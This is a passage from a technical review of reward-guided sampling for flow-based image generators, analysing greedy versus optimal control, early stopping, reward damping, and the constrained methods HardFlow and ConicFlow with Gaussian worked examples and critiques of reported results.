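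The tangent-space argument cannot by itself explain why FMRG-J did better than FMRG-E in Huang and colleagues' preference experiments. Those experiments finished with an unguided flow-map step, and an exact flow map sends every state to the surface, even after a push in the wrong direction. Any method that finishes this way will therefore end on the surface, whether or not it uses the Jacobian. Without early stopping, the printed algorithm instead ends with a push at $t=1$. The flow map is the identity at that time, so even FMRG-J applies the raw reward gradient, including any component that points off the surface.

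The argument also doesn't show that the push is tangent to the surface. Multiplying by $J^\top$ discards the perpendicular part of the gradient, but it can also stretch and rotate what remains. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* that the correction stays within the data's subspace when the data follow a Gaussian distribution that fills a flat subspace and the denoiser is exact and linear. They state that the result does not extend to nonlinear denoisers.

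Keeping the Jacobian points the push in the steepest direction and avoids using control energy on changes that the model will later undo. Without it, a push along $\nabla r$ changes the reward of the flow-map endpoint at a rate proportional to $\nabla r^\top J\,\nabla r$, which can be negative. The rate cannot be negative for the posterior mean, because its Jacobian is proportional to a covariance matrix. This may help explain why FlowChef and FlowDPS can work without the Jacobian. A learned flow map may also be inaccurate at states unlike those in its training data, and pushes that include the Jacobian may be less likely to lead there.

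In experiments by Feng and colleagues, the benefit of including the Jacobian depended on the task. Including it more than halved the FID for enlarging photographs, made little difference for deblurring and more than doubled the FID for filling in a patch. On the planning tasks, it raised the average score by 8 points, on a scale where an expert scores 100.

### Classifier-free guidance as a control problem

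Classifier-free guidance uses no external reward. It takes the model's prediction without the prompt and extrapolates past its prediction with the prompt. Two papers from October 2026 interpret this extrapolation as a control.

*CACFG* (Collins, Vice et al., 2026) uses a deterministic sampler. The control is the clean image toward which the sampler moves at each step, and its squared distance from the prediction without the prompt is penalized. The final reward is $\log p(x\mid\text{prompt}) - \log p(x)$, which is high for images that fit the prompt much better than a typical image does. *CACFG* assumes that the value function equals this same log-ratio at every noise level, then solves for an additional path cost that makes the assumption true, whereas one normally fixes the costs and solves for the value function. Classifier-free guidance is the optimal control for the resulting problem.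 The same procedure could make many other guidance rules optimal, so the result does not explain why classifier-free guidance works well.

The formulation led Collins and colleagues to limit the length of the predicted clean latent code, because the control can be arbitrarily large at high guidance strengths. They set the limit so that 95% of Gaussian vectors would fall within it. With ordinary guidance at a strength of 7.5, 40% of sampling paths exceeded it. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the limit improved FID or left it about equal, and the gain grew with guidance strength. The limit lowered the HPSv2 preference score, which Collins and colleagues attribute to that score's known bias toward saturated colors.

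Wang, Ye and colleagues use the stochastic control problem with a KL penalty for departing from the prompt-conditioned model. Their reward is the same log-ratio. They approximate the optimal correction by evaluating this reward at the posterior mean and passing its gradient back through the denoiser, so the result has the same form as DPS. On ImageNet, the method lowered the FID of DiT-XL/2 from 2.27 to 2.04 with 250 steps and from 7.58 to 4.44 with 25 steps. The practical version approximates the Jacobian, recomputes it only at some steps and smooths the correction over time, so the subspace theorem does not apply to it.

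## What does a higher inverse temperature do to the samples?

Raising $\lambda$ moves samples closer to the reward's peak and makes them more alike. The balance between the two effects depends on the method, and for bell-curve data it can be calculated exactly. Huang and colleagues solve a one-dimensional model in which the unguided samples have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the starting noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward is $-(x-a)^2$. The guided samples then also follow a bell curve:

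| Method | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Reward tilt | $\dfrac{\mu + 2\lambda\sigma^2 a}{1+2\lambda\sigma^2}$ | $\dfrac{\sigma^2}{1+2\lambda\sigma^2}$ |
| Exact optimal control | $a + \dfrac{\mu-a}{1+\pi\lambda\sigma}$ | $\dfrac{\sigma^2}{(1+\pi\lambda\sigma)^2}$ |
| Greedy guidance | $a + (\mu-a)\,e^{-\pi\lambda\sigma}$ | $\sigma^2 e^{-2\pi\lambda\sigma}$ |

For large $\lambda$, the variance falls as $1/\lambda$ under the tilt, as $1/\lambda^2$ under exact control and exponentially under greedy guidance. With $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and a reward peak at 1.5, the formulas give these values:

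| Method | Mean, λ = 0.75 | Standard deviation | Average reward | Mean, λ = 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0 | 0.50 | −2.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Reward tilt | 0.41 | 0.43 | −1.37 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Exact optimal control | 0.81 | 0.23 | −0.53 | 1.24 | 0.09 |
| Greedy guidance | 1.04 | 0.15 | −0.24 | 1.49 | 0.004 |

At $\lambda = 3$, greedy guidance sends practically every starting noise to the same output, which is mode collapse in its simplest form.

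Huang and colleagues conclude that, for a given $\lambda$, greedy guidance gives the highest average reward, followed by exact control and then the tilt. This order holds in the example but not for every target. The tilt moves the mean farther than exact control whenever $\sigma$ exceeds $\pi/2$. With $\sigma = 4$, a peak 10 units from the mean and $\lambda = 0.05$, the average reward is −21 under the tilt and −33 under greedy guidance. The same $\lambda$ multiplies different penalties in the two problems, so equal values of $\lambda$ do not imply equally strong guidance.

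### Exact and greedy control give the same family of outputs

Huang and colleagues observe that exact and greedy control pull samples toward the same path and differ only in how strongly they pull. The predicted endpoint, $y_t = X_{t,1}(x_t)$, makes the consequence easy to see. In this model its derivative with respect to the current state is the same for every sample:

$$M_t = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2+t^2\sigma^2}}, \qquad \int_0^1 M_t^2\,dt = \frac{\pi\sigma}{2}.$$

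A push $u_t$ moves the predicted endpoint $y_t$ at the rate $M_t u_t$. The greedy push is $2\lambda M_t(a-y_t)$, so the gap between $y_t$ and the peak $a$ shrinks at the relative rate $2\lambda M_t^2$. By the end, a fraction $e^{-\pi\lambda\sigma}$ of the original gap remains.

For exact control, moving the endpoint by $D$ takes at least $2D^2/(\pi\sigma)$ of energy. Minimizing $D^2/(\pi\lambda\sigma) + (a-y_0-D)^2$ over $D$ leaves a fraction $1/(1+\pi\lambda\sigma)$ of the gap $a-y_0$.

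Both methods therefore move each unguided sample $\bar x_1$ a fixed fraction $f$ of the way to the peak:

$$x_1 = \bar x_1 + f\,(a-\bar x_1).$$

The mean moves by the fraction $f$, and the standard deviation shrinks to $(1-f)\sigma$. As $\lambda$ runs from zero to infinity, $f$ runs from 0 to 1 under both methods, so both trace the same family of distributions. Greedy guidance with constant $\lambda'$ gives the same samples as exact control with $\lambda$ if

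$$\lambda' = \frac{\log(1+\pi\lambda\sigma)}{\pi\sigma}.$$

For the example with $\lambda = 0.75$, this gives $\lambda' \approx 0.50$, and the greedy rule uses only 5% more control energy to produce the same samples. The extra concentration of greedy guidance in this example therefore comes from the size of the constant, and a smaller constant removes it.

No such rescaling makes either control equivalent to the tilt. When the tilt moves the mean by a fraction $f$, the standard deviation shrinks only to $\sqrt{1-f}\,\sigma$. For example, a tilt strong enough to match exact control's mean of 0.81 has a standard deviation of 0.34, compared with 0.23 for exact control. Even a perfect solution of the deterministic problem produces less varied samples than the tilt for the same shift in mean.

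### Early stopping in the Gaussian model

One remedy that Huang and colleagues propose for mode collapse is early stopping. If guidance ends at time $t_s$, the remaining fraction of the gap is

$$\exp\left[-2\lambda\sigma\arctan\left(\frac{\sigma t_s}{1-t_s}\right)\right].$$

In the example with $\lambda = 0.75$, stopping at $t_s = 0.3$ gives a standard deviation of 0.43, the same as under the tilt. Huang and colleagues present this as recovering the tilt's variance. But the mean is 0.22, about half the tilt's 0.41.

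The stopped samples still belong to the same family, as they would under any schedule $\lambda_t$, because the schedule changes only the rate at which the gap shrinks. Stopping at 0.3 gives exactly the same samples as full-length greedy guidance with a constant $\lambda$ of about 0.10.

Huang and colleagues prove that greedy guidance has the same variance as exact control for some stopping time. At $\lambda = 0.75$ that time is about 0.77, and the means also match by the argument above.

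Early stopping also wastes control energy in this model. Greedy guidance with constant $\lambda$ gains reward equal to its control energy divided by $\lambda$, as shown earlier. Early stopping uses a $\lambda_t$ of either 0.75 or zero, so the same relation holds with $\lambda = 0.75$. The stopped run gains the same reward as the weaker full-length run, so it uses about 7.4 times as much energy.

A Gaussian model with a single width therefore gives no reason to stop early instead of lowering $\lambda$.

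### Early stopping on images

The image experiments suggest that the timing matters. Huang and colleagues tested FMRG-J, the version of their method that uses the Jacobian, with the human-preference reward and four stopping times. For each stopping time, they reported the best GenEval benchmark accuracy across the other settings.

| Network calls | Stop at 0.25 | Stop at 0.50 | Stop at 0.75 | No early stopping |
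|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.768 | 0.762 | 0.745 | 0.748 |
| 100 | 0.800 | 0.796 | 0.787 | 0.779 |

Early stopping seems to do more than weaken guidance, since a full-length run with a smaller step size did not do as well, provided that the search included small enough steps. With four images for each of the 553 prompts, the standard error of each score is roughly 0.7 percentage points if the images are independent. The 2.1-point gain at 100 calls is modest, at about twice the standard error of the difference, and the 0.4-point difference between stopping at 0.50 and at 0.25 could easily be chance.

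The runs in this comparison also differ in step size. After the stopping time, the flow map finishes the image in one call, so a run that stops at 0.25 can take steps about a quarter as long during the guided part. Some of the gain may come from these shorter steps.

The pictures show a clearer difference. Full-length guidance produced the artifacts mentioned earlier, and quality improved as the stopping time decreased from 0.75 to 0.25. GenEval's object detectors mostly miss such artifacts. The benchmark also scores each image separately, so it can't measure whether images from different starting noises became more alike, as the Gaussian model predicts.

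Early stopping helped FMRG-E, the version without the Jacobian, enlarge photographs when few calls were available, but it mattered less when there were more. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the greedy approximation becoming more accurate as calls increase. More steps reduce overshooting, but they bring the sampler closer to the continuous greedy rule, which still differs from optimal control.

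A Gaussian model with several widths offers a possible explanation for the benefit on images. Suppose that the data vary independently along several directions, each with its own $\sigma$. Stopping at $t_s$ then has the same effect along each direction as multiplying $\lambda$ by

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\sigma t_s}{1-t_s}\right).$$

For $t_s = 0.25$, this factor is 20% along a direction with $\sigma = 1$ but only 2% along a direction with $\sigma = 0.1$. Guidance acts on narrow directions mainly near the end of sampling, so stopping it early leaves them largely unguided. Lowering $\lambda$ instead would weaken guidance by the same factor in every direction.

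This also brings early stopping closer to the tilt. Under weak guidance, the tilt moves the mean along each direction by $2\lambda\sigma^2(a-\mu)$, while full-length greedy guidance moves it by $\pi\lambda\sigma(a-\mu)$. Stopping early changes the greedy shift to approximately

$$2\lambda\,\frac{t_s}{1-t_s}\,\sigma^2(a-\mu),$$

which is the tilt's shift with a smaller $\lambda$. For $t_s = 0.25$ and $\sigma$ up to 1, the approximation is within 4%.

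If the wide directions correspond to an image's layout and the narrow ones to its fine texture, early stopping would let the reward influence the layout and leave the texture to the pretrained model. That would be consistent with the artifacts disappearing. But this explanation remains a conjecture, because images do not follow a bell curve and the bell-curve analysis omits the rescaling that FMRG-J applies to its pushes.

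### Too few continuations

Methods that target the tilted distribution can also concentrate their samples too much. Practical samplers estimate the exact correction, $\nabla\log h_t$, by averaging $e^{\lambda r}$ over a small number $k$ of random continuations. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that the bias of this plug-in estimate is enough by itself to cause over-optimization, even with Gaussian data and a quadratic reward.

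With one continuation, the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the estimate becomes $\lambda$ times the reward gradient at a random endpoint, carried back to the current state. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the randomness averages out as the sampler takes more, smaller steps, but the bias remains. For bell-curve data, the push is the DPS push with weight $(1-t)/t$ from the previous section, which is too strong by a factor of $1+2\lambda s_t^2$, where $s_t^2$ is the posterior variance.

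Under the memoryless schedule, the standard deviation of the guided samples shrinks to $\sigma e^{-\lambda\sigma^2}$, compared with $\sigma/\sqrt{1+2\lambda\sigma^2}$ under the tilt. The mean can overshoot the reward's peak, which happens once $\lambda\sigma^2$ exceeds about 0.85. In one of their simulations, the data have variance 0.5 in each direction, the peak is 2.5 units from the mean and $\lambda = 3$. The formulas give these values along the direction of the peak:

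| Method | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward tilt | 1.88 | 0.35 |
| Plug-in estimate, one continuation | 3.07 | 0.16 |
| Greedy flow-map guidance | 2.50 | 0.001 |

Adding continuations reduces the bias slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that turning the one-continuation distribution into the $k$-continuation one never requires moving a sample by more than a constant times $\sqrt{\log k}$. They conclude that removing the bias takes exponentially many continuations. The theorem is strongest for rare, extreme samples. Turning one bell curve into another of a different width requires moving samples in the tails by unlimited distances, so no finite $k$ can reproduce the tilt there. How fast typical samples improve depends on the constant, which varies with the data and $\lambda$.

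Estimating the correction from reward values instead of gradients does not solve the problem either. Takakura and colleagues show that this estimator, known as REINFORCE, can be biased even when the plug-in estimate is not. The error from using less noise than the memoryless schedule partly offsets the plug-in bias, but Dandapanthula and Boffi find that no practical noise schedule recovers the tilt.

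### Reward damping

Dandapanthula and Boffi propose to correct the one-continuation estimate by dividing out the excess factor. Their method, reward damping, replaces the constant $\lambda$ with

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda s_t^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{s_t^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} + \left(\frac{t}{1-t}\right)^2.$$

It needs no extra network calls, and it recovers the tilt exactly for Gaussian data with the same spread in every direction. In the simulation above, $\lambda_t$ starts at 0.75, reaches 1 halfway through generation and 2.8 at $t=0.9$, and ends at 3.

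Damping weakens guidance early because it acts on the correction for the tilt, whose weight $(1-t)/t$ is large at first and vanishes at the end. Early stopping instead removes late guidance from the greedy rule, which with constant $\lambda$ would keep applying it until $t=1$.

For this reason, damping does not carry over to flow-map guidance. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that no choice of $\lambda_t$ makes the greedy push equal to the exact correction. The family of outputs derived earlier gives a stronger result for a single width. Under any schedule, greedy guidance multiplies the standard deviation by $1-f$, whereas the tilt would multiply it by $\sqrt{1-f}$.

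An image model has no single known $\sigma$, so Dandapanthula and Boffi treat it as a setting to tune. They guided FLUX.1-dev with several rewards and compared the pictures:

- One reward favored a bright circle in the upper right of the picture. Ordinary guidance removed a welder from the scene to brighten that area, while damped guidance kept him.
- A reward for blueness led ordinary guidance to produce a flat blue image without the artist and candles that the prompt described. In another picture it washed the orange out of a fox's fur. The damped versions kept the artist and the candlelight, and left the fox orange in a blue sweater.
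- With ImageReward, ordinary guidance ignored a request for a scene split between a miner underground and his family at dinner. Damped guidance followed it.

Reward hacking is easy to recognize with the color and brightness rewards, because an image can score higher on them without showing the scene in the prompt. Dandapanthula and Boffi judge damping to be at least as effective as using eight continuations, with an eighth of the computation per step.

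The settings make it hard to attribute the results to the damping schedule itself. Most damped runs used $\lambda = 100$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, for which $\lambda_t$ is 33 at the start, 34 halfway through and 48 at $t=0.9$. For most of generation, this is nearly the same as using a constant $\lambda$ near 33. A fair test would compare the two, but only the artist prompt had a close match, at 30. For a prompt asking for a vibrant market scene, ordinary guidance used $\lambda = 50$, while the damped value never fell below 67, so the more balanced colors of the damped picture may come from stronger guidance. Each condition had four images, and the settings varied between prompts.

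### Which method concentrates samples more?

Dandapanthula and Boffi also directly compare the one-continuation plug-in estimate with FMRG. Both methods use the reward gradient at a single endpoint, which is random for the plug-in estimate and comes from the flow map for FMRG.

FMRG's mean never overshoots the peak in the Gaussian model, but its standard deviation shrinks by $e^{-\pi\lambda\sigma}$, compared with $e^{-\lambda\sigma^2}$ for the plug-in estimate. FMRG therefore concentrates samples more whenever $\sigma$ is below $\pi$. Simulations with a narrow and a wide target confirmed the reversal. The formulas give these standard deviations for the two cases:

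| Unguided variance | λ | Reward tilt | Plug-in, one continuation | FMRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 1.95 | 0.81 | 1.14 |

The first row is probably closer to image models, whose latent codes usually have a spread similar to the starting noise. On FLUX.1-dev with the blueness reward, both methods tinted the whole image blue when their pushes had the same scale.

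Dandapanthula and Boffi call all of this reward hacking, by which they mean optimizing the reward at the expense of fidelity to the model's distribution. In the Gaussian examples, the samples lose variety even though the reward is not flawed, so over-concentration does not require an imperfect reward network. It can also occur without estimation error, since exact deterministic control concentrates samples more than the tilt does in the first example of this section.

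### Choosing between distant modes

Guidance tends to move samples too far within a mode, or group of similar samples, and often moves them too little between modes. The exact correction for the tilt weighs every mode by its share of the data, its compatibility with the current state and its expected value of $e^{\lambda r}$, so a distant mode with a high enough reward can attract the sample strongly. A single endpoint usually lies in the mode the sample is already heading toward, so its gradient contains little information about the others.

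In the earlier example with two equal groups and a penalty $R$ on negative samples, FMRG and the plug-in estimate with any finite number of continuations leave half of the samples positive. Under the tilt, the positive share would be $1/(1+e^{-\lambda R})$, or 99.3% at $\lambda R = 5$. Exact deterministic control would also make more than half of the samples positive. If a negative sample's starting noise is close enough to the boundary, moving it across takes so little energy that the avoided penalty outweighs it.

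Best-of-$n$ selection raises the positive share to $1-2^{-n}$ regardless of $\lambda$ and $R$, so it can also exceed the share under the tilted distribution. At $\lambda R = 1$, the tilted distribution has a positive share of 73%. The best of two gives a similar 75%, but the best of eight gives 99.6%.

A test on a two-dimensional checkerboard shows both kinds of error in one model. The base model sampled evenly from 18 squares, and a smooth reward favored points near one location. Dandapanthula and Boffi measured a total variance of 0.46 under the tilt, 1.93 for guided samples with one continuation, and 1.40 with eight. The plug-in samples were too spread out overall because many stayed in distant squares. Combining damping with best-of-$n$ selection brought them much closer to the tilt.

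For a test on images, Dandapanthula and Boffi asked FLUX.1-dev for a roadside diner with a neon sign and used a vision-language model to judge whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. They generated 20 images per method and estimated the average score of the best of $n$:

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
| Plug-in, one continuation | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
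| Plug-in, eight continuations | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Plug-in, one continuation with damping | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

Ordinary guidance with one continuation lowered the score it was meant to raise. Dandapanthula and Boffi describe this as reward hacking, but in reward hacking the measured reward goes up, so this looks more like a failure to optimize. Damping corrected the failure, although its advantage over no guidance is within the margin of error for 20 images. With the best of 16, all four methods scored nearly the same.

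Selecting the best of four unguided images also took relatively little time. Each unguided image took 7 to 15 seconds, so four took 28 to 60 seconds, and the best of the four scored 0.885 on average. One image guided with eight continuations took 37 to 76 seconds and scored 0.776 on average. The same vision-language model supplied the reward, chose the best image and gave the final score, so these scores could overstate how often the sign was readable.

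## Do planning ahead and hard constraints improve on the greedy rule?

Greedy guidance computes each push as if no guidance will follow. At each step, receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, plans pushes over a short window of $H$ steps rather than the whole trajectory, applies only the first one, and plans again from the state it reaches. Khalafi and colleagues' ConicFlow applies this idea to flow models and can also impose constraints on the finished sample.

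### What a short plan gains

In the earlier example with no drift, the sample starts at 0 and the reward is $-(x-1)^2$. Suppose that the controller replans continuously over a window of length $w$. The best constant push over the window minimizes $wu^2/(2\lambda) + (x+wu-1)^2$, which gives

$$u = \frac{2\lambda(1-x)}{1+2\lambda w}.$$

A window of length zero gives the greedy rule, and a window that covers all the remaining time gives the optimal one. At $\lambda = 10$, the total costs are:

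| Window length | 0 (greedy) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | All remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.084 | 0.053 | 0.048 |

Planning over a quarter of the trajectory removes 92% of the excess cost. However, until the window reaches the end of the trajectory, the planning rule is the greedy rule with a smaller constant, $\lambda/(1+2\lambda w)$. Tuning the constant alone reduced the cost to 0.067 in an earlier section, so a fair comparison should use the best constant for the greedy rule too. Planning can help more when later pushes affect the best direction of the current push as well as its size.

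### Allowing for later guidance with a single factor

TOCFlow, the method of Gao and colleagues, accounts for later guidance without planning a sequence of controls. It handles constraints of the form $h(x_1) = 0$ with the reward $-\tfrac12\lVert h(x)\rVert^2$. The value function then satisfies the same Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation as before.

To approximate this function, TOCFlow follows the predicted endpoint and treats its Jacobian as constant, as described earlier. Finding the best new endpoint in every direction would require solving a linear system with one equation per constraint. TOCFlow searches only along the greedy direction, where the answer has a closed form:

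$$u = -\lambda\tau g, \qquad \tau = \frac{\lVert h(\hat x_1)\rVert^2}{\lVert h(\hat x_1)\rVert^2 + \lambda(1-t)\lVert g\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\hat x_1 = X_{t,1}(x)$, and $g$ is the gradient of $\tfrac12\lVert h(X_{t,1}(x))\rVert^2$ with respect to the current state. Without the factor $\tau$, the formula is the greedy rule. Greedy guidance already computes everything in it, so $\tau$ adds almost no computation.

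In the example with no drift, $\tau = 1/(1+2\lambda(1-t))$, and TOCFlow reproduces the optimal control exactly. With a real velocity it is only approximate, because the Jacobian changes along the trajectory. For Gaussian data with standard deviation 1, the reward $-(x-a)^2$ and $\lambda=1$, the greedy push at $t=0$ is 4.1 times the optimal one, and TOCFlow's is 1.4 times. The formula requires a reward that is minus a squared violation, with a known best value of zero, so it does not apply directly to a preference score.

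Gao and colleagues tested TOCFlow on three scientific problems. For fluid flow through a porous material, it reduced the error in the governing equation by an order of magnitude compared with the baselines, while standard projection methods failed to converge. In robot path planning, it eliminated the collisions that remained under ordinary gradient guidance and avoided the sharp kinks that projection introduced. For images of turbulence, it reproduced the known distribution of energy across scales more accurately.

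### Why strong guidance does not enforce a constraint

A squared penalty reduces a violation but does not remove it. Gao and colleagues prove what happens to the output distribution at both extremes of the control penalty. As the penalty grows to infinity ($\lambda\to0$ in the notation used here), the control energy vanishes and the output distribution converges to that of the pretrained model.

When the penalty vanishes ($\lambda\to\infty$), the outputs concentrate on the set where $h = 0$. Let $c_+$ and $c_-$ be the largest and smallest factors by which the flow can stretch a small displacement of the starting noise. For constant $\lambda$, the theorem shows that the squared Wasserstein distance between the limit and the model's distribution is at most $(c_+/c_-)^4$ times the smallest value possible for any distribution that satisfies the constraint. If $c_+ = 2$ and $c_- = 1/2$, the bound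 is 256 times that minimum, so the theorem alone does not show that the limit is close to the nearest such distribution.

When the data follow a bell curve and one coordinate must equal zero, the limit is exactly the nearest distribution. At finite $\lambda$, the previous section's formula for exact control applies, with a reward half as steep. If the coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, reducing the violation to 1% of its unguided value requires $\lambda\approx63$. Even a small remaining violation may be unacceptable in some applications, such as when a robot's path must avoid a wall.

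### HardFlow: a constrained problem at every step

Li, Alim and Azizan (2025), in *HardFlow*, instead add the requirement $h(x_1)\le0$ to the control problem itself. The function $h$ can have several components, and each must be zero or negative. HardFlow plans one step at a time and predicts the finished sample with the posterior mean. (Khalafi and colleagues describe it as checking the constraint at the end of the current step, but the original method checks it at this prediction.)

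After an ordinary Euler step to time $t_+$, the sampler splits the state into a clean estimate $\hat x_1$ and a noise estimate $\hat x_0$. It then solves

$$\min_z\; \frac{t_+^2}{2\lambda\,\Delta t}\lVert z-\hat x_1\rVert^2 - r(z) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad h(z)\le 0,$$

and sets the new state to $t_+z + (1-t_+)\hat x_0$. This is the same split-and-recombine update that MPGD uses, with a constrained optimization in place of a gradient step. The generative network does not appear inside the optimization, so a standard solver can handle it.

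At the last step, $t_+ = 1$ and $z$ is the finished sample, so it satisfies the constraint whenever the solver succeeds. Projecting an unguided sample onto the allowed set would give the same guarantee. The earlier steps are useful because they make the final correction smaller, which should keep the sample more realistic.

Those early corrections can be inefficient. HardFlow holds the noise estimate fixed when it recombines it with the corrected clean estimate, although changing the state alters both estimates. For Gaussian data with standard deviation $\sigma$, a correction at $t=0.5$ meant to move the clean estimate by a distance $d$ moves it by $d/2$ if $\sigma=1$ and by about $d/100$ if $\sigma=0.1$. The sampler must then correct the same violation again at later steps, which uses more control energy. Li and colleagues note that the approximation improves toward the end of sampling and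 suggest skipping control in the early steps.

The HardFlow experiments covered robot control, a maze, a fluid equation and face editing. The table gives the share of trials or images that met the constraint. OC-Flow and gradient guidance treated the constraint as a penalty, while the projection methods moved intermediate states onto the allowed set.

| Task | Unguided | OC-Flow | Gradient guidance | Best projection method | HardFlow |
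|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm avoiding obstacles | 6% | 14% | 18% | 76% | 100% |
| Ball avoiding obstacles in a maze | 2% | 4% | 88% | 30% | 100% |
| Fluid equation with limits on the state | 0% | 22% | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Face editing with limited visual change | – | 3% | 0% | 94% | 100% |

The first three tasks had 50 trials each, and the last had 200 photographs with five prompts. Projecting at the final step should also enforce the constraint, so the projection methods' collisions probably came from solver failures or from plans that the simulated robot could not follow closely. In face editing, HardFlow's constraint only slightly weakened the match with the text. HardFlow had a CLIP score of 0.317 and took 51 seconds per image, compared with 0.322 and 158 seconds for OC-Flow.

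### ConicFlow: longer windows and multipliers

ConicFlow solves the same constrained problem with two changes: it can plan more than one step, and it adjusts a weight for each constraint as sampling proceeds. These weights, called multipliers, turn the constraints into part of the reward. During each window, the sampler uses the modified reward $r(x) - \sum_i\mu_i h_i(x)$, where the multiplier $\mu_i$ is never negative. It then updates each multiplier:

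$$\mu_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu_i + \eta\,h_i\big).$$

A constraint's multiplier grows while the predicted sample violates the constraint and shrinks when the sample satisfies it by a margin. The next window starts with the updated multipliers.

Suppose the velocity is zero, the starting point is 0 and the only requirement is $x_1\ge1$, so that $h(x) = 1-x$. At $\lambda=1$, the best endpoint for a given multiplier $\mu$ is $x_1 = \mu$. If the multiplier starts at 0 and $\eta=0.5$, the multiplier and the endpoint both go through 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 and approach 1. At $\mu=1$ the endpoint meets the constraint exactly with a finite $\lambda$, which no squared penalty can achieve, but a small violation can remain after a finite number of updates.

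The sampler must also evaluate the reward and constraints at some state. The simplest choice is the state at the end of the window, but an image there is still partly noise. ConicFlow's other version instead evaluates them on the finished sample that the unguided model would produce from that state, which it predicts by simulation or with a flow map.

With a one-step window, this second version is close to greedy guidance, but its push satisfies the greedy formula at the state after the push instead of the state before it, which prevents overshooting. In the example with no drift at $\lambda=10$, where greedy steps made the sample oscillate, one-step planning closes two-thirds of the remaining gap at each of the ten steps.

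### Error bounds

Khalafi and colleagues bound how far the cost of the resulting sample can exceed the optimum. With $N$ sampling steps, windows of $H$ steps and $K$ multiplier updates per window, the bound has the form

$$\frac{C_1}{N} + C_2\,\frac{N-H}{N} + \frac{C_3}{\sqrt K}.$$

The terms account for the finite step length, the short window and the unfinished adjustment of the multipliers. $C_3$ also depends on the number of steps. When the sampler evaluates the predicted finished sample, $C_2 = \tfrac12\lambda\kappa^2G^2$, where $\kappa$ is the most that the flow can amplify a small displacement and $G$ is the steepest slope of the reward plus a term that grows as the constraints become harder to satisfy. When it evaluates the end of the window instead, $C_2$ depends on how fast the model moves the sample on its own.

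The bound for the predicted endpoint is the smaller of the two whenever $\kappa\le\sqrt2$. For one-dimensional Gaussian data, $\kappa = \sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, so this holds when $\sigma$ is at most 1.

The proofs for the window and the multipliers assume that the velocity is affine (linear plus a constant) in the state, the reward is concave and the constraint functions are convex. They also require every window to have a plan that satisfies the constraints with some margin. On straight training lines with Gaussian noise, the exact velocity is affine only if the data are Gaussian, and neural-network preference scores are not concave, so the bounds do not cover image generation. Even where they apply, the bounds can be very loose. In the example with no drift, at $\lambda=10$ with a window of 0.25, the middle term is 15, while the actual excess cost is about 0.04.

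### Easy and difficult rewards in two dimensions

Khalafi and colleagues first compared ConicFlow with HardFlow and FMRG on points that form two crescents, or "moons". Each run used 16 steps and 512 samples. For every value of $\lambda$, they searched over each method's other settings and kept the best result.

One reward favored points near the upper moon, which the model already produces often. Small pushes were enough, and FMRG nearly matched ConicFlow's balance between reward and control energy.

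The other reward was a smooth bump centered above the upper moon, away from the data. Unguided samples scored 0.06 on average, and the top of the upper moon scored only 0.69. As $\lambda$ increased, FMRG used more control energy with little gain in reward. This is consistent with the earlier identity for greedy guidance, in which the energy equals $\lambda$ times the gain, so the energy keeps growing in proportion to $\lambda$ once the reward stops rising. ConicFlow with a window of four steps matched HardFlow and did better when the deviations were small. With eight steps, it reached the highest rewards with the least energy of any method.

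Planning clearly helps on this task, but the reward here peaks away from the data. On an image model, a method that reaches such a peak more efficiently may just be better at reward hacking.

### Image editing with FLUX

For images, Khalafi and colleagues used FLUX.1-dev with the flow map that Huang and colleagues distilled. The model generated a 256 by 256 pixel picture from one prompt, such as "a portrait of a man", and the reward scored it against another, such as "a smiling face". ConicFlow planned two of the eight sampling steps at a time.

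Khalafi and colleagues ran each method at many values of $\lambda$ and averaged its reward gain over the range of control energies that all three methods reached, weighting each tenfold increase in energy equally. This avoids comparing the methods at a single $\lambda$.

| Reward | ConicFlow | HardFlow | FMRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.065 |
| ImageReward | 2.048 | 1.279 | 1.278 |
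| PickScore | 6.158 | 1.736 | 2.670 |

Each number averages only four combinations of prompt and random seed, and two of the four used the same prompts. ConicFlow beat HardFlow on all 12 problems and beat FMRG on 11. Its lead over HardFlow on CLIP is smaller than the standard error of either average.

The comparison also favors ConicFlow by design, because ConicFlow minimizes control energy. Low energy does not guarantee a realistic picture, as an earlier section showed. Khalafi and colleagues show example edits that stay closer to the original at similar rewards, but the numerical comparison includes no independent measure of image quality.

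The FMRG baseline may also not have been run with its best settings. It used the plain $\lambda$ rule, without the rescaled pushes that Huang and colleagues chose for images, and apparently without early stopping. The appendix is inconsistent about whether the baseline used the endpoint Jacobian. The formula includes the Jacobian, but the text describes ConicFlow as the only method that passes gradients through the generative network.

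ConicFlow's results took much more computation. With the settings behind the table, one image took a median of 626 seconds on an RTX A5000 graphics card, compared with 46 seconds for HardFlow, 43 for FMRG and three to four without guidance. Khalafi and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison at roughly equal running times, using a faster version of ConicFlow that predicts the finished sample in one flow-map call:

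| Method | Time per image | Median reward gain | Median control energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConicFlow | 124 s | 4.16 | 84.6 |
| HardFlow | 123 s | 2.39 | 555.2 |
| FMRG | 128 s | 1.84 | 32.5 |

ConicFlow still had the largest gain. But FMRG used its extra time for more gradient updates within each of the eight steps, which did not help. It had already reached a gain of 2.39 with an energy of 87.0 in 33 seconds. More sampling steps might have been a better use of the time.

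### How much comes from planning ahead?

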